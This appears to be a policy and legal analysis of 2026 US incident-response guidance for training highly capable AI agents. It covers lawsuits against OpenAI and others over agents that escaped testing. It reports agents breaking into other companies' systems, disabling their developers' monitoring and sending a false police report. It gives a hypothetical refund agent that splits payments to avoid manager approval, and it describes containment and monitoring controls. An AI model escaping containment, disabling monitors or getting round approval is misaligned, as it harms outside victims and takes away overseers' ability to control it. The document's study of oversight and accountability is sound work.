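### The ten voluntary practices

In October 2026 the American agencies NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice that covers many more incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It has ten practices in five stages. The last column gives illustrative examples.

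| Stage | Practices | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of staff and the organisation | Block the test agents from the internet and rehearse an escape |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Checking and securing the monitors | Set an alarm for outside connections and make sure the agents can't switch it off |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity | Stop the agents and save their logs |
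| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting | Repeat the escape test after closing the gap |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying the government<br>10. Sharing information publicly | Call the company whose system the agents entered, then tell the authorities and publish an account |

The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points. Developers should limit each agent to the access its task requires, restrict communication between agents, and allow network connections only to approved destinations where possible. They should also decide in advance how serious an incident must be to trigger each response.

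Monitoring is a particular weakness. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and restrain the models they test. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that federal agencies warn against relying only on AI systems for this and recommend independent outside auditors. The agencies also want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

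The practices on reporting are voluntary, like the rest. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, defines incident reporting as formal notification to a designated authority, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society. The October practices do not require developers to do either. The agencies "strongly encourage" adoption (NSA, 2026), but there is no penalty for declining.

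### What counts as a control incident

The October document defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The actions must compromise either the explicit or implicit limits its operator set on the task or the controls that ensure human oversight, but they do not need to affect any outsider. If nothing went wrong but there was a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident, the event is a "near-miss".

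Suppose the online shop's refund agent divides a €300 refund into three payments of €100 to settle a complaint quickly, so that no manager has to approve it. Because nobody told the agent to do this and it got around human oversight, this is a control incident if the shop considers it significant. If a customer's email had instead contained a hidden instruction to divide the payment, NIST, NSA and CISA would treat the agent as having followed an instruction, even though it came from an attacker, and the shop would have an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

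The NSA's press release describes control incidents more narrowly than the document does, as actions with "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The document's definition covers an agent that disabled an internal alarm and did nothing else, but a company that read only the press release might not count this as an incident.

The definitions in the practices and the laws overlap only partly.

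| Event | Control incident? | Critical safety incident under SB 53? | Reportable under the EU code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test agent breaks into another company, but injures nobody | Yes | Only if it also deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk, or the damage was enormous | Probably, if the breach is serious and the code covers the model |
| Agents secretly disable their developer's monitoring | Yes | Possibly | Only if this amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach or leads to other listed harm |
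| A criminal tells an agent to steal a company's data | No | No, unless the harm is catastrophic | Probably, if the breach is serious |
| An agent follows its instructions but gives medical advice that kills someone | No | Probably not, because nobody lost control of it | Yes |

Some control incidents involve no break-in. Four advocacy groups sued five AI companies in California in November. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleges that an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If nobody instructed the agent to send it, this could be a control incident under the October document, which includes unauthorised communications with outsiders. SB 53 would probably not require the incident to be reported.

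The October definition is more useful for learning from mistakes, because it includes small failures and near-misses. It would work less well as the trigger for a legal duty to report. Developers would have to decide what counts as "significant" and which limits were "implicit", and a regulator could receive thousands of reports about agents that merely opened the wrong file. A law based on the definition would first need a scale for scoring severity, which the agencies leave for future work.

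### What victims can expect

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and to create a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel would be useful because Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did. But the practices give victims no right to be told about an incident, to see the agent's logs or to receive compensation.

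Existing law often makes the victim responsible for reporting a break-in. If a test agent copied 50,000 patients' records from a clinic, American breach-notification laws would generally require the clinic to tell its patients, and European data protection law would usually give it 72 hours to tell a regulator. The AI company might have no duty under SB 53 to report anything. The clinic couldn't tell its patients where the records went unless the AI company shared its logs.

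A planned federal rule would have the same gap. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks to CISA within 72 hours. The rule implementing it was still pending in late September, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). The rule would help CISA learn of an agent's attack on a power company, but mainly through the company's own reports.

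SB 53 lets members of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. A victim could use this route if it knew that an AI agent was responsible and whose agent it was. A genuine agent ID might help the victim find this out, but an agent that has escaped from a test is unlikely to present one.

In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, improve information sharing, and clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, though the victims of a break-in often belong to none of these groups.

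### California's suit against OpenAI

A company with no duty to report a break-in may still have broken other laws. A person who broke into Hugging Face could face prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, which is difficult if no employee told the agents to break in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not consider a charge under the present law. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju replies that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it didn't know what its agents could do. Each break-in strengthens this argument, but knowing that agents sometimes escape is still different from knowing that one is entering a particular computer.

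California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He filed a civil suit in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two laws on its first page, neither of which is SB 53.

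| | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance law |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Conduct that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the public |
| How the state applies it | OpenAI allegedly misled people about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without adequate ones | OpenAI's testing allegedly endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet |
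| What a court can order | Changes to the business, repayment, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation | An end to the nuisance |

The state alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its models during experiments, broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations.

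OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta support his first point. But a common practice can still be unreasonable, and the fact that other laboratories had the same problem would not excuse a false statement about safeguards.

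The complaint's introduction compares OpenAI's conduct with the company's own policies and public assurances, and doesn't use the October practices as a measure of reasonable care. That is probably the stronger argument. In *Elledge*, the playground case, voluntary standards helped to show what reasonable care required, but those standards existed before the child fell. Advice from October 2026 is weak evidence of what OpenAI should have done in July. The state could still cite the older NIST cybersecurity guidance that the practices draw on, and the practices would be more relevant to any later break-in.

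The size of the penalties will depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting each misleading statement to each user could make the maximum far larger. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than a penalty of either size. California Attorney General Bonta argues in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

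The advocacy groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property through the unfair practice. This could be a serious obstacle for groups whose own computers were not attacked.

### OpenAI's new safety rules

OpenAI changed its own rules while the state was investigating. It paused some training for two weeks in August, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes the rules that now apply:

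- Its most advanced training runs have no live internet access.
- Its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them.
- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Staff must prepare safety cases, meaning structured arguments, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough.
- A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

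The 35-second limit would have done little by itself in July, because someone has to notice a problem before ordering a halt, and OpenAI says it did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it days later. The internet ban and the containment tests address the cause more directly.

A safety case could use network settings and the results of attempted escapes to argue that an agent can't leave its test environment. Its value depends on whether the evidence covers the ways the argument could fail. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A safety case that assumed the configuration was correct would have missed the mistake. The review of staff use also matters because a model can do damage inside a company long before customers see it.

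If OpenAI writes, reviews and approves its own safety cases, the conformity assessment term for them is "self-declarations". Outsiders could enforce the new rules only in certain circumstances.

| Who could act | On what basis | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | SB 53 | OpenAI included the rule in its published safety framework and broke it |
| New York's authorities | The RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same |
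| California's attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission | Laws against deceptive business practices | OpenAI misled the public about following the rule |
| A California court | An order or settlement in the present suit | The order includes the rule, and OpenAI disobeys it |
| A customer | A contract | OpenAI promised the customer that it would follow the rule |

If the review of staff use appears only in a blog post, skipping it once would not violate SB 53's duty to follow the framework, though the state might argue that the post misled the public. A court order would be harder to escape than a rule in the framework, because OpenAI can revise the framework by itself but would need the court's permission to change the order.
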